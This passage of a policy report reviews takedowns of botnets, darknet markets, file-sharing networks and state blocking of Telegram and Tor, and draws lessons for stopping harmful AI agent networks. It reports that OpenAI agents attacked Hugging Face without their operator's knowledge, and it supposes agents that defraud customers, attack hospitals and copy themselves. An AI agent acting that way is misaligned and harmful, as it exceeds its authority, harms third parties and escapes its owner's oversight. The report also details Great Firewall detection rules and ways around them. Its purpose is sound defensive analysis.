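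Sality shows that defenders can halt a network with no central server, but that this is much harder than halting one with a central server. Police used ordinary warrants against botnets with about 200 times as many devices. Sality was also unusually easy to target for a peer-to-peer network in one respect, because its protocol never changed and defenders had years to study it.

### How long the effects last

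Most botnet takedowns have little effect after six weeks, according to a widely repeated finding from *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015), which measured spam. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) includes the finding in its review of earlier research.

Edwards and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so any message sent to them was almost certainly spam. Over a decade, it received more than 127 billion messages, which the researchers traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider, they divided the number of addresses that sent spam by the number of customers and called the result "wickedness". Ife and colleagues describe this measure as the total spam from each provider. This slight difference matters little, because Edwards and colleagues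 got nearly the same results when they counted messages per customer.

The study then built a statistical model that predicted each week's level from the previous week's and from factors such as national income. It added 12 takedowns to the model to test whether the level changed more than expected in the weeks after each. Six were followed by a fall in the first week.

| Takedown | Method | Change in the first week | Change over six weeks |
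|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cutting communications | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Cutting communications | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cutting communications | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cutting communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Of the six takedowns in this table, only Bredolab and Rustock were still associated with a fall over six weeks. Of the six not in the table, Waledac was associated with a fall of 3.5 percent and the rest with increases. Spam-sending rose after nine of the 12 takedowns, so "little effect after six weeks" understates the result. The researchers chose six weeks because they found no significant later changes that they could attribute to a takedown.

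The increases do not prove that takedowns backfire. The study measured spam from every source, so a takedown could have destroyed its target while other spammers took over the business. Some takedowns also happened too close together for the model to separate their effects. All the data came from one spam trap, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics cannot establish cause. The study examined whether takedowns reduce overall harm, not how often they permanently disable a particular botnet.

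Physical seizure seems to work better than cutting communications, but the evidence is thin. It rests on Bredolab and Rustock in the spam study and on a smaller comparison by Ife and colleagues, who followed three malware operations after police acted against them in late 2015. They used data on downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled once a week for a year. Dorkbot and Upatre used fewer servers after police seized infrastructure belonging to Dorkbot and to a partner of Upatre. Dridex expanded during a sinkholing campaign of about 60 days.

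There are other explanations for the difference. Dorkbot's activity was erratic even before the seizure. Dridex's operators may have distributed their malware from servers that the sinkhole did not cover, or increased their activity because they knew the police were after them. Dridex would also have been hard to stop by seizing servers, because the machines it used were in up to 35 countries and many belonged to ordinary websites and file-sharing services.

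Repeated takedowns may also lose their effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined two waves of police action against websites that sell DDoS attacks. Visits to the seized sites fell by 80 to 90 percent after the first wave and were close to zero a year later. Some of the sites came back under new domain names. The second wave reduced traffic to these returning sites by 70 percent, but the traffic recovered after two weeks.

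Botnets return partly because their operators often remain free. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, Pyotr Levashov was the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Waledac and Storm. Defenders disrupted Waledac in 2010, Kelihos in 2011 and a new version of Kelihos in 2012. Kelihos was still operating when police arrested Levashov in 2017. After the FBI uninstalled Qakbot's malware in 2023, the botnet's alleged leader found other ways to supply ransomware gangs, according to the Justice Department.

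Measures against the business side of spam may have reduced it more than the takedowns did. Edwards and colleagues found that the overall pattern of spam changed in December 2010 and again in June 2012, with a decline after each change. They suggest that better spam filters may explain the earlier one. Before the later one, researchers had found that a handful of banks processed most of the payments from spam victims, and Visa had tightened its rules for merchants. Spammers then reported trouble keeping a way to accept credit cards. The timing is only suggestive, but it is consistent with fraudulent sellers finding it easier to replace a server than a way of getting paid.

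### Machines that stay infected

Even a lasting takedown can leave most of a botnet's machines infected. Conficker is the clearest example, because its operators abandoned it soon after defenders took over its domain names in 2009. Asghari and colleagues analysed more than five years of records from its sinkhole and found that nearly a million machines were still infected at the end, although the security update that prevented infection was released before the worm appeared.

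Several countries had set up national centres to help clean up infected machines. The centres collected the machines' addresses, passed them to internet providers, and offered owners advice and removal tools. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared. Cleanup seemed to take even longer than it took people to replace their old Windows XP computers.

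Internet providers may have decided that contacting customers about a botnet without an operator was not worthwhile. But machines infected with Conficker were still vulnerable to other attackers, and some were also infected with GameOver Zeus. If Sality follows the same pattern, many of its 15,000 machines will stay infected until their owners replace them.

### Where agents differ from bots

The comparison with botnets works best for agents that run without their owner's knowledge or against the owner's wishes. An agent that broke into strangers' computers and copied itself there would pose much the same problem as a botnet, and defenders could use many of the same methods against it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were similar in that OpenAI did not know what they were doing, but it could shut them down once it found out.

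Most agents are lawful, and their owners chose to install them. An owner who learns that an agent is misbehaving can turn it off or update it, which makes cleanup much easier than it was with Conficker, but only if the owner is willing. The owner of the fraudulent bakery's agent would ignore any warning, and others may be slow to act if their agents are harming only strangers.

Lawful agents also make some methods harder to use. Nobody has a legitimate need for a botnet, so defenders can break up the whole network. Sending false peer lists through an open agent network could stop the fraudulent bakery from taking orders, but it could also cut off John's agent and every honest bakery. Defenders would need a way to isolate particular agents and a legal basis for interfering with software that people are using on purpose.

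Bots and agents also differ in how much they can do without orders. Cutting a bot off from its operator prevents new attacks, although malware already installed may continue to steal. An agent with its own model can plan its next steps without direction. Isolating the bakery's agent from its owner would achieve little as long as customers could still reach it.

Agents might also be harder to deceive. Sality's bots accepted any machine as a peer, whereas protocols such as ANP let agents check each other's identities with cryptographic keys. This protects honest users from impostors but makes it harder for defenders to pose as a peer that an agent already trusts. Defenders could still join under their own identities if the network is open to everyone. GameOver Zeus was taken down even though it too had defences against false peer lists.

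Speed may be the most important difference between these botnets and agent networks. Kimwolf's operators took weeks to replace their domain names with a blockchain directory, and Sality's never fixed their protocol. A capable agent might find and repair such a weakness within hours. However, the main agent protocols are public, which would give defenders an advantage they lacked against Sality. They would not have to spend years working out how the network operates, and could design and test a way to isolate harmful agents before they needed it.

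## Takedowns of file-sharing networks and darknet markets

When courts or police closed a file-sharing network or darknet market, many of its users looked for another. Agent networks will also have users who want them, some of whom will profit from harmful agents. These cases are therefore a better guide to what people do after a shutdown than botnets are, because most owners of infected computers would be glad to see a botnet go.

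### Napster, Grokster and LimeWire

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index showing who had each song. Record companies sued, and US courts ordered Napster to keep infringing songs out of the index. Napster couldn't filter them reliably enough and switched the service off in July 2001, which stopped searches for everyone at once. But the songs remained on millions of computers, and many users moved to newer programs such as Kazaa, Morpheus and Grokster.

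These programs had no company index to switch off, because users' own machines held the indexes and answered searches. In 2003, a federal judge found that even if Grokster and the company behind Morpheus shut down entirely, people could keep sharing files almost as before. The judge and an appeals court ruled that the companies were not liable, partly because they had so little control. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2005, holding that a company is liable if it distributes software with the aim of encouraging infringement. Grokster settled that November and stopped distributing its program. In Hu and Rong's terms, the ruling closed an accountability gap but left the incapacitation gap open, because people who already had the software could keep using the network.

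LimeWire was one of several programs that connected to the Gnutella network. In October 2010, a court ordered its developer to disable searching, downloading and uploading in the software. The developer could do this only in recent versions, so older copies kept working. Within weeks, someone was circulating an altered version that the developer did not control.

Surveys by the market research firm NPD suggest that some LimeWire users moved to FrostWire, a program based on LimeWire's public code. Among Americans who downloaded music over peer-to-peer networks, the share using LimeWire fell from 56 percent in the quarter before the order to 32 percent in the quarter of the order, while the share using FrostWire rose from 10 to 21 percent. The share of US internet users who got music over these networks fell from 16 percent at the end of 2007 to 9 percent at the end of 2010, but much of that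 decline came before the order.

### BitTorrent and site blocking

BitTorrent, released in 2001, divided the work among more parties. Someone who wants a film first gets a small file or link that identifies it, usually from a website such as The Pirate Bay. In the original design, the person's software then contacts a server, called a tracker, that lists the machines sharing the film, and downloads pieces from many of them at once.

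Police and courts could act against both the websites and the trackers. Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers in May 2006, but the site was back within days. By then, BitTorrent programs could also find one another through a distributed lookup system, in which users' machines keep the lists of who is sharing each file. The Pirate Bay turned off its own tracker in 2009 because its users no longer needed it. Courts could still act against the websites and against individual users, whose internet addresses are visible to others sharing the same file. They could also order internet providers to block a site for their customers.

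Danaher and co-authors measured the effect of three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the UK by comparing the browsing records of heavy users of the blocked sites with those of people who had rarely or never visited them. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users turned to other piracy sites and did not increase their use of lawful ones. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used paid streaming services roughly 7 to 12 percent more. Whether users move to another illegal service therefore seems to depend on how many such services defenders close at once and whether a lawful alternative is available. Napster's users had few lawful alternatives in 2001, since Apple did not open its music store until 2003.

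Shutdowns had less effect on the people who supplied pirated files. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) describes an earlier study by Décary-Hétu of international police operations against the groups that copy and release films, games and software. After each operation, the study found no significant change from the existing trend in the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

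### Hidden servers with a single operator

Darknet markets are shopping sites, mostly for illegal drugs, that run as Tor hidden services. The address of a hidden service comes from a cryptographic key that its owner generates, so no registrar can suspend it. The visitor and the server connect through two chains of relays that meet in the middle, which hides each one's internet address from the other. Some states block Tor as a whole, but police who want to close one market have to find its server.

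Despite this concealment, a typical market is as centralized as eBay. One operator runs the site, stores the sellers' accounts and reviews, and often holds each buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Anyone who finds the server can close the market and may be able to read its records. The operator can also disappear with the money, which is known as an exit scam.

Even a very large number of hidden sites may have a single operator. Digital Watch's *Europol-backed operation shuts down thousands of dark web fraud sites* reports that in March 2026, German authorities led an operation with 23 participating countries that closed more than 373,000 dark web sites. According to AML Intelligence's *Global cybercrime crackdown*, one operator ran them all. Hiding gave that operator almost five years after the investigation began in mid-2021, but it did not remove the single point where authorities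 could halt the activity.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni note that after police closed several markets in 2013 and 2014, users discussed moving to a decentralized design such as OpenBazaar, in which buyers and sellers deal directly. Few users moved, and Arps and Christin, who monitored OpenBazaar for about 14 months up to September 2019, found only around 80 users active at once on an average day. Sellers apparently stayed on markets that police could close because OpenBazaar had hardly any customers, although it may also have been too inconvenient to attract them.

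### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Silk Road, the first of these markets, opened in 2011. The FBI estimated its total sales at about $200 million. On October 2, 2013, the FBI closed the site, seized more than $33 million in bitcoin, and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, while he was logged in as its administrator. In the six weeks after the closure, the number of sellers doubled on one rival, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. Some of Silk Road's former moderators later ran Silk Road 2.

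Police closed three large darknet markets, Silk Road 2, Cloud Nine and Hydra, in November 2014 as part of Operation Onymous, which involved 16 European countries and the US and led to 17 arrests. Two other markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied all five using copies of their pages that an independent researcher had collected from January 2014 to March 2015. The data covered 226,297 listings and 7,280 sellers. They estimated sales from the number of reviews, since buyers usually leave one.

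The table shows what share of each group of sellers was still active on Agora or Evolution after the operation.

| Where the sellers had traded before | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
| On both kinds | 86% | 89% |

Sales across the five markets fell for only about nine weeks after the operation, then rose to roughly twice their earlier level. The first row does not show this recovery, and on its own would suggest that the operation drove nearly all of its targets out of business. Evolution came to account for about 72 percent of reviews. Prices did not rise, although economists would expect sellers who face a greater risk of arrest to charge more.

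The two findings are compatible, because newcomers and established sellers on the surviving markets could have taken over the trade. Some of the missing sellers may also have returned under names that the researchers couldn't link to their old ones, so 8 percent is better read as a minimum. Gaps in the data also ruled out formal tests of the changes' statistical significance. The markets had been growing quickly before the operation, and nobody knows how much they would have grown without it.

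A larger study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, used nearly 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. It reports a significant drop of 627 sellers after Operation Onymous, which involved police from 17 countries, and a larger drop of 910 after Evolution closed in March 2015. Evolution's operators shut the market themselves, without police involvement, and took their customers' money.

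### The secret takeover of Hansa

In 2017, police planned an operation around users' tendency to move to another market when one closes. Dutch investigators had received a tip about the location of the server for Hansa, a medium-sized market. After Hansa's administrators were arrested in Germany, the investigators copied the server and secretly ran the market for 27 days. During that time, the FBI took down AlphaBay, then the largest market, with a reported 40,000 sellers and more than 200,000 customers. Because the FBI kept quiet about its role, AlphaBay's users did not know why the site had vanished, and many moved to Hansa.

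The Dutch police turned off the encryption of private messages on Hansa so they could read buyers' street addresses. *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), from IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, reports that the police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. They closed the market on July 20 and announced the operation.

Unlike an ordinary seizure, which only removes one market, this operation gave users reason to fear that the police might be running the next. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for signs of that fear on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. They examined all 220 sellers who registered on its forum in July and August 2017, and used a search engine for darknet markets to find where each had traded before. The search engine matched sellers by username or by the cryptographic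 key they used to sign messages.

Half of the new sellers came from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The remaining 40 percent had no traceable history. Of the 131 sellers with a history, about two-thirds had kept the same username and key. After the police revealed the Hansa operation, the number of sellers without a history kept growing, while the number arriving from Hansa stopped growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many experienced sellers had abandoned their old identities. Those sellers would have lost their reviews and regular customers.

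The inference is reasonable, but comparing 50 percent with 2 percent exaggerates the difference. Hansa was far smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market even if the two closures had been identical. Some sellers without a history may really have been beginners. The study also ended within weeks of the closure, too soon to show whether sellers rebuilt their reputations.

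Some buyers and sellers kept using darknet markets. New users on Dream Market's forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60, and IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reports that listings on a rival called TradeRoute rose from 14,914 to 17,816. The takeover also required the police to let a drug market operate for almost four weeks. At about 1,000 transactions a day, they allowed roughly 27,000 sales. That may be acceptable when it identifies thousands of customers, but defenders could not use the same method against an agent whose every action might be disastrous.

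### Closures in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, police in five countries took down Archetyp, a drug market that had operated since 2020. It had more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in total sales. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), police arrested its alleged administrator in Barcelona, took its infrastructure in the Netherlands offline, and acted against a moderator and six of its biggest sellers. The Record reports that investigators had spent years tracing the site's payments and mapping how it worked.

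Two other large markets, Abacus and MGM Grand, shut soon afterwards. Europol suspects that their operators feared being next and left with their users' money. If so, one takedown led three markets to close. *Dark Web*, a summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), cites an allegation that Abacus had handled more than 70 percent of sales on markets that used bitcoin.

The BlackOps market opened in July 2025 with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Listings are a poor measure of sales because a seller can post the same goods on several markets, but the growth fits Europol's view that users move to other markets when a popular one closes.

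Closing a market can help police arrest its users long after the site has gone. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, led to 354 arrests. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that investigators pursued people who had traded on five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp, as well as people using forums and messaging services. *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026) puts the money seized at more than $234 million. An earlier operation, RapTor, led to 270 arrests with the help of intelligence from four of the same markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*.

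These arrests are mainly punishment, but they can also discourage others. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024) found that an arrest deterred small sellers most, and deterred sellers of dangerous drugs more than other sellers. This suggests that arrests may reduce the number of sellers more than they reduce the quantity sold.

Darknet markets lasted 16 months on average between 2010 and 2023, and Europol reports that they have since become shorter-lived. It describes a trade split among smaller, more specialized sites whose users distrust one another. Yet UNODC cites an estimate of $2.5 billion in darknet market sales for 2025, about 30 times Silk Road's average of roughly $80 million a year. This makes it hard to argue that takedowns in Europe and America ended the trade, but it does not show that they failed, because the estimates come from different methods and the largest markets in 2025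 served mainly Russian speakers.

### Ending, moving and distrust

A shutdown can end an activity, move it elsewhere or damage the trust it depends on, and one operation can do all three to different degrees.

| Shutdown | Did the service end? | Did activity move? | Did it damage trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | Yes | Yes, to programs without a central index | Little sign of it |
| LimeWire, 2010 | Only in recent versions | Partly, to FrostWire and others | Little sign of it |
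| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Yes, for three large markets | Sales recovered, but few sellers moved under recognizable names | For about two months |
| Hansa, 2017 | Yes | Few sellers moved under recognizable names | Probably, at least for some weeks |
| Archetyp, 2025 | Yes | Probably, since a new market grew quickly | Probably, since two rival markets closed |

Courts and police were good at shutting down particular services, but none of these five shutdowns ended the wider activity. When it did shrink, as music sharing had by 2010, people also had lawful alternatives.

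Trust matters most to sellers who depend on repeat business. A drug seller with hundreds of good reviews loses a lot by starting again under a new name, while the fraudulent bakery loses much less because it relies on customers who have never heard of it. A network could make starting again harder by giving new sellers little visibility or by holding their payments until customers confirm delivery. The bakery would then need to deliver real cakes for a while before it could steal much.

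Open agent protocols could weaken this kind of pressure. If an agent's reviews are attached to a key that its owner holds, the agent can take them to another directory. This protects honest agents from a platform that fails or treats them unfairly, but it also means closing a directory will do little damage to a harmful agent with good reviews. Defenders would have to discredit the key itself, and other directories would have to accept their evidence.

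The bakery is easier to stop than a drug seller in one respect, because its customers have no reason to follow it to a new network. They are victims who want cakes and can buy them from an honest baker. People who hire an agent to break into computers or launder money have no lawful substitute, and would probably go looking for it after a takedown, as Silk Road's customers did. Cutting off payments may do more against such agents than removing a listing. On darknet markets, for example, buyers who have lost money in an exit scam or a seizure have good reason to hesitate before depositing more.

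All of these measures reduce the volume of harm, which is a sensible goal for piracy, drugs and ordinary fraud, but an emergency may require a complete stop. Permanently driving 92 percent of drug sellers out of business would be a major success for the police, but if defenders stopped 92 percent of 1,000 agents attacking hospitals, the remaining 80 could continue the attack and perhaps copy themselves. A temporary reduction can still be enough if it gives defenders time to remove the weakness that the agents exploit. Operation Onymous depressed sales for nine weeks without stopping the drug trade, but most hospitals could install a security update in that time.

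## State blocking of Telegram, Tor and other networks

Police can seize a server only if they can reach it, and some networks have servers abroad or no servers at all. A state can try to stop its residents from connecting to such a network, because their traffic has to pass through internet providers on its territory. The network keeps running everywhere else, but it can lose many of its users in that country. Russia has tried this twice against the messaging app Telegram. The first attempt, between 2018 and 2020, failed, and the second, in 2026, was much more successful.

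### Six ways to block a network

A state can interfere at any step as a messaging app connects to its server and exchanges messages. The phone first looks up the server's name to get its numerical address, then connects to that address. The two machines then set up encryption and begin to exchange messages.

To block a service by name, internet providers return no address, or a false one, when a phone looks the name up. *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026) describes how Russia's regulator removed youtube.com from its name servers, so routers could no longer find YouTube's address. Most encrypted web connections also send the site's name before encryption starts, so a filter can drop any connection that includes a banned name. To block a service by address, providers refuse to carry traffic to certain IP addresses, whatever name the user looked up.

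Equipment for traffic inspection, or deep packet inspection, examines the data itself for patterns typical of a banned service. It can also slow the service down. Zhang and Sastry (2025) write in *Censorship Chokepoints* that users are less likely to notice a slowdown because it resembles ordinary network trouble.

If a state suspects that a foreign server is an entrance to a banned network, it can probe the server by connecting to it as a user would, and block it if it responds as such an entrance would. A state can also press companies to remove an app from their stores or to stop hosting it. As a last resort, it can cut off internet access in a city or a whole country.

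People often get around a block by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, which sends their traffic through a machine elsewhere. The state then has to find and block that machine too.

| Method | Cost to lawful users | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Everything under that name disappears, lawful or not | A foreign lookup service, or a VPN |
| Address | Unrelated services at the same addresses fail | Moving to new addresses |
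| Traffic inspection | Innocent traffic that looks similar fails, and the state can monitor everyone | Disguising traffic as ordinary web browsing |
| Probing | Small, because the state checks before it blocks | Servers that ignore strangers |
| App stores and hosts | Users may lose updates, including security fixes | Installing the app from a website, or changing host |
| Cutting connections | Everyone in the area goes offline | Very little, apart from satellite links |

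### Russia's first ban on Telegram

On April 13, 2018, a Moscow court approved a ban on Telegram, which had refused to give the security services access to encrypted messages. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, first told internet providers to block Telegram's own IP addresses. Meduza (2018), an independent Russian news site, reported that Telegram got around this by using Amazon's cloud. Roskomnadzor then blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon's addresses, and then more than a million of Google's.

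To enforce its ban on Telegram, Russia blocked IP addresses in large ranges, one of which covered more than a million. The total reached almost 16 million by April 17, the day after enforcement began, and The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) reported almost 18 million nine days later. That was only about 0.4 percent of all IPv4 addresses, but many belonged to cloud providers that host thousands of unrelated services.

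A Moscow resident writing in Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) found Amazon's shop, Google's search engine and an airline's check-in page down in one weekend. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of affected services, including cinema ticket sales and a dentist's scanner. Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks were responsible, and Meduza could not verify the cause of each failure.

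Pressure on companies achieved little at first. The Moscow Times reported that Roskomnadzor asked Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their app stores. After ten days, Roskomnadzor reported no progress with Amazon. Amazon had cooperated more over Zello, a walkie-talkie app also banned in Russia. Meduza (2018) reported that Amazon asked Zello to stop using its servers to evade the ban, but Zello moved to other servers.

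Telegram's Russian audience grew from around 15 million to 30 million during the ban, according to Ridl, a site that analyses Russian politics. The ban evidently did not prevent this growth, though it probably did not cause it either, since Telegram's worldwide audience also roughly doubled over those two years.

Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020. Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020) quotes the official reason, that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, was ready to fight terrorism and extremism. Freedom House's *Russia* (2020) says the decision depended on Telegram's cooperation, including its willingness to hand over personal information. The ban had also failed. Roskomnadzor had already cut its blacklist to about 650,000 addresses. Kolomychenko's *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (2026) explains that blocking millions of addresses had risked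 paralysing the whole Russian internet.

### New equipment and laws

Kolomychenko attributes the failure partly to a lack of equipment. In 2018, not every provider or region could inspect traffic, and Telegram could easily evade address blocks. A 2019 law provided for a national system of domain names, separate from the international one, and required every provider to install filtering equipment, known as TSPU, which the state supplies and controls. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) explains that the authorities can use TSPU to intercept and manipulate traffic or shut connections off. Russia could therefore look for Telegram's traffic on every provider's network instead of trying to block its addresses.

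The second campaign was gradual. In August 2025, Roskomnadzor blocked calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, citing fraud and sabotage. BISI's *Russia’s WhatsApp Ban* reports that the agency blocked new registrations in October, and that more than 90 percent of attempts to connect to WhatsApp's servers were failing by the end of the year. Roskomnadzor also began blocking the three most popular VPN protocols in December, and by February 2026 it had blocked 469 VPN services.

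Roskomnadzor started slowing Telegram nationwide on February 10, 2026. A day later, it blocked WhatsApp completely and removed its domains from the national domain name system. Officials said both apps had broken Russian law. The full block of Telegram that the media expected on April 1 did not happen, but Meduza (2026) reported that for many people the app had already stopped working without a VPN in March. By June, neither app worked without a VPN.

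The state also supplied a replacement, the messaging app Max, launched in March 2025 by VK, a company with close ties to the government. From that September, every phone sold in Russia had to have Max preinstalled. Schools and universities had to move their communications to it, and some people reported that they could not use the government services website without it. According to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026), Max lacks end-to-end encryption, which would keep its operator from reading messages. Durov called the restrictions an attempt to force people onto an app built for surveillance.

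### How far use of Telegram and WhatsApp fell

The available measurements disagree, partly because they count different things.

| Measurement | Telegram | WhatsApp | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users, January to May 2026 | Down 49%, to 40.2 million | Down 43%, to 25.6 million | Up 37%, to 68.6 million |
| Monthly users, February to June 2026 | From 95.7 to 75.7 million | No June figure | From 77.5 to 86.2 million |
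| Monthly Android users, September 2025 to September 2026 | From 91 to 114 million | From 82 to 57.9 million | No figure |

Telegram's daily audience fell by about half while its monthly audience fell by about a fifth, which suggests that many people kept the app but opened it less often. *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) gives the daily figures. In the second row, the February figures are from Human Rights Watch, and the June figures are from the research company Mediascope, as reported by Meduza (2026).

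The third row is harder to reconcile with the others. It comes from the analytics company Digital Budget, as reported in CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). An audience of 114 million on Android alone would be nearly four in five people in Russia, so the figure may be too high. But Digital Budget also found that WhatsApp's audience grew in July and August for the first time in a year, which could mean people were getting used to VPNs.

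Telegram lost casual users more readily than committed ones. For *Russia has been blocking Telegram for months* (2026), Meduza interviewed people who run popular channels. They reported little or no lasting loss of readers, and one said that opposition channels in general were keeping their views while entertainment channels had lost as much as 35 percent. Readers of opposition news had a strong reason to install a VPN, and their channels had often told them how.

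Some users moved to foreign apps that Russia had not blocked. The South Korean app KakaoTalk's Russian user base grew 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to nearly 1.3 million. By late July, KakaoTalk and the Turkish app BiP were malfunctioning in Russia. InternetUA's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026) reports a Ukrainian government body's view that this was probably deliberate. The Russian authorities gave no explanation, and Ukraine is not a neutral observer.

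Russia is still strengthening its filters. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports a plan to spend nearly 60 billion rubles on traffic filtering over three years, and another to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. In late November, Antipov's *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* (2026) reported that Telegram proxies were lasting only minutes. By then the filters could restrict individual connections without blocking all the surrounding infrastructure, which Roskomnadzor had been unable to do in 2018.

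### How China's Great Firewall recognizes disguised traffic

China's Great Firewall monitors and filters traffic between the country and the rest of the internet. China doesn't publish the firewall's rules, so researchers infer them by sending test messages across the border and recording which connections fail. Wu, Sippe and colleagues used this method to study a filter that appeared in November 2021 (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, USENIX Security conference, 2023).

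The filter targeted proxies that encrypt every byte they send. Ordinary web encryption, known as TLS, begins with a partly readable greeting. Fully encrypted traffic has no greeting and looks like random noise, which proxy developers had hoped would leave censors with nothing to recognize. Instead of defining what such traffic looks like, the filter let through whatever looked ordinary and treated the rest as suspect. It examined the first packet of data from the user and allowed the connection if any of these was true:

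- The packet began like TLS or an unencrypted web request.
- Its first six bytes were printable characters, such as letters and digits.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- On average, no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 of the eight bits in each byte were ones.

The last rule works because random data averages four ones per byte. The greeting that Google's Chrome browser sends averages only 1.56.

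Wu and colleagues tested these rules on 1.7 billion connections at an American university, where they expected hardly any proxies, and found that the filter would have blocked about 0.6 percent. This small error rate can cause a lot of overblocking because proxies are rare. If one connection in 1,000 uses a proxy and the filter catches every one, then out of a million connections it would block 1,000 that use a proxy and about 6,000 that don't.

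China seems to have reduced this damage by using the filter sparingly. Of 5.5 million foreign addresses that Wu and colleagues tested, 98 percent were unaffected. The rest were mostly in data centres where anyone can rent a server and set up a proxy, and there the filter blocked only about 26 percent of the connections that met its criteria. A connection that met the criteria by mistake therefore usually got through, but someone who opened ten connections to a proxy had a 95 percent chance of triggering a block, which cut them off from the proxy for three minutes.

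Wu and colleagues shared their findings with proxy developers, who began changing their software in January 2022. The new versions still worked in February 2023. According to a timeline Wu later presented, China stopped this form of blocking in March 2023, after starting to block some TLS-based proxies in October 2022.

In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied "airports", underground businesses that sell access to proxies for getting past the Great Firewall. They found 3,431 active airports and surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the firewall. Fifty-five percent of respondents used airports, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month. The survey reached people through circumvention forums, so it does not measure how many others never try to bypass the firewall.

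Connecting through an airport was often faster than connecting directly to sites that China does not block. The user connects to a machine inside China, which sends the traffic abroad, reportedly over a leased private line that avoids congestion at the firewall. But airports give the state other control points. Most accept payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government monitors, and the authorities often take airports down. Many airports also censor what their customers can reach. Of 15 that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked sites of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and nine blocked overseas news outlets.

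### Tor

Basic blocking of Tor is easy because Tor publishes the addresses of its relays, the volunteer machines that carry its traffic. Tor's software needs these addresses, but a state can use the same list to block every relay on it. Tor responds with bridges, which are entry relays it does not list publicly, and with tools that disguise the traffic.

China was already looking for these hidden entrances in 2012. According to Wu and colleagues, the Great Firewall identified likely Tor connections by the unusual list of encryption options they sent when connecting, then probed the servers to check. Ethiopia inspected traffic for the same feature that year. Zhang and Sastry cite measurements of interference with servers of Tor or I2P, a similar network, in China, Iran, Oman, Qatar and Kuwait. Nasha Niva reported that Russia also removed Tor's website from its national name system in February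 2026. This makes the software harder to download but does not affect relays, so existing copies can still look for them.

When a country blocks Tor's public relays, direct use of Tor there usually falls sharply and use of bridges rises. Bridges tend to make up only part of the loss, particularly where the state keeps finding and blocking them. Blocking a popular site can also increase Tor use, because people look for a way around the block. Tor estimates its number of users from requests made by its software, so the estimates show the direction of these changes more reliably than their exact size.

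### Control at the edge of the network

Russia cut Telegram's daily audience by about half without needing the company's cooperation or control over its servers or founder. A peer-to-peer network would be exposed to some of the same methods, because its members also connect through internet providers. Removing a network's operator therefore leaves these chokepoints in place. In Russia, the 2019 law strengthened them by putting state-controlled equipment into every provider's network.

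These chokepoints are useful against crime only if a state can tolerate the disruption, which affects many people who have done nothing wrong. Kolomychenko notes that Russian soldiers used Telegram to send battlefield coordinates and that the app carried about 40 percent of the country's influencer advertising. Mobile internet shutdowns affected even more people. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes Russians returning to cash and paper maps, and reports complaints from regional governors and pro-war reporters who rarely criticize the state.

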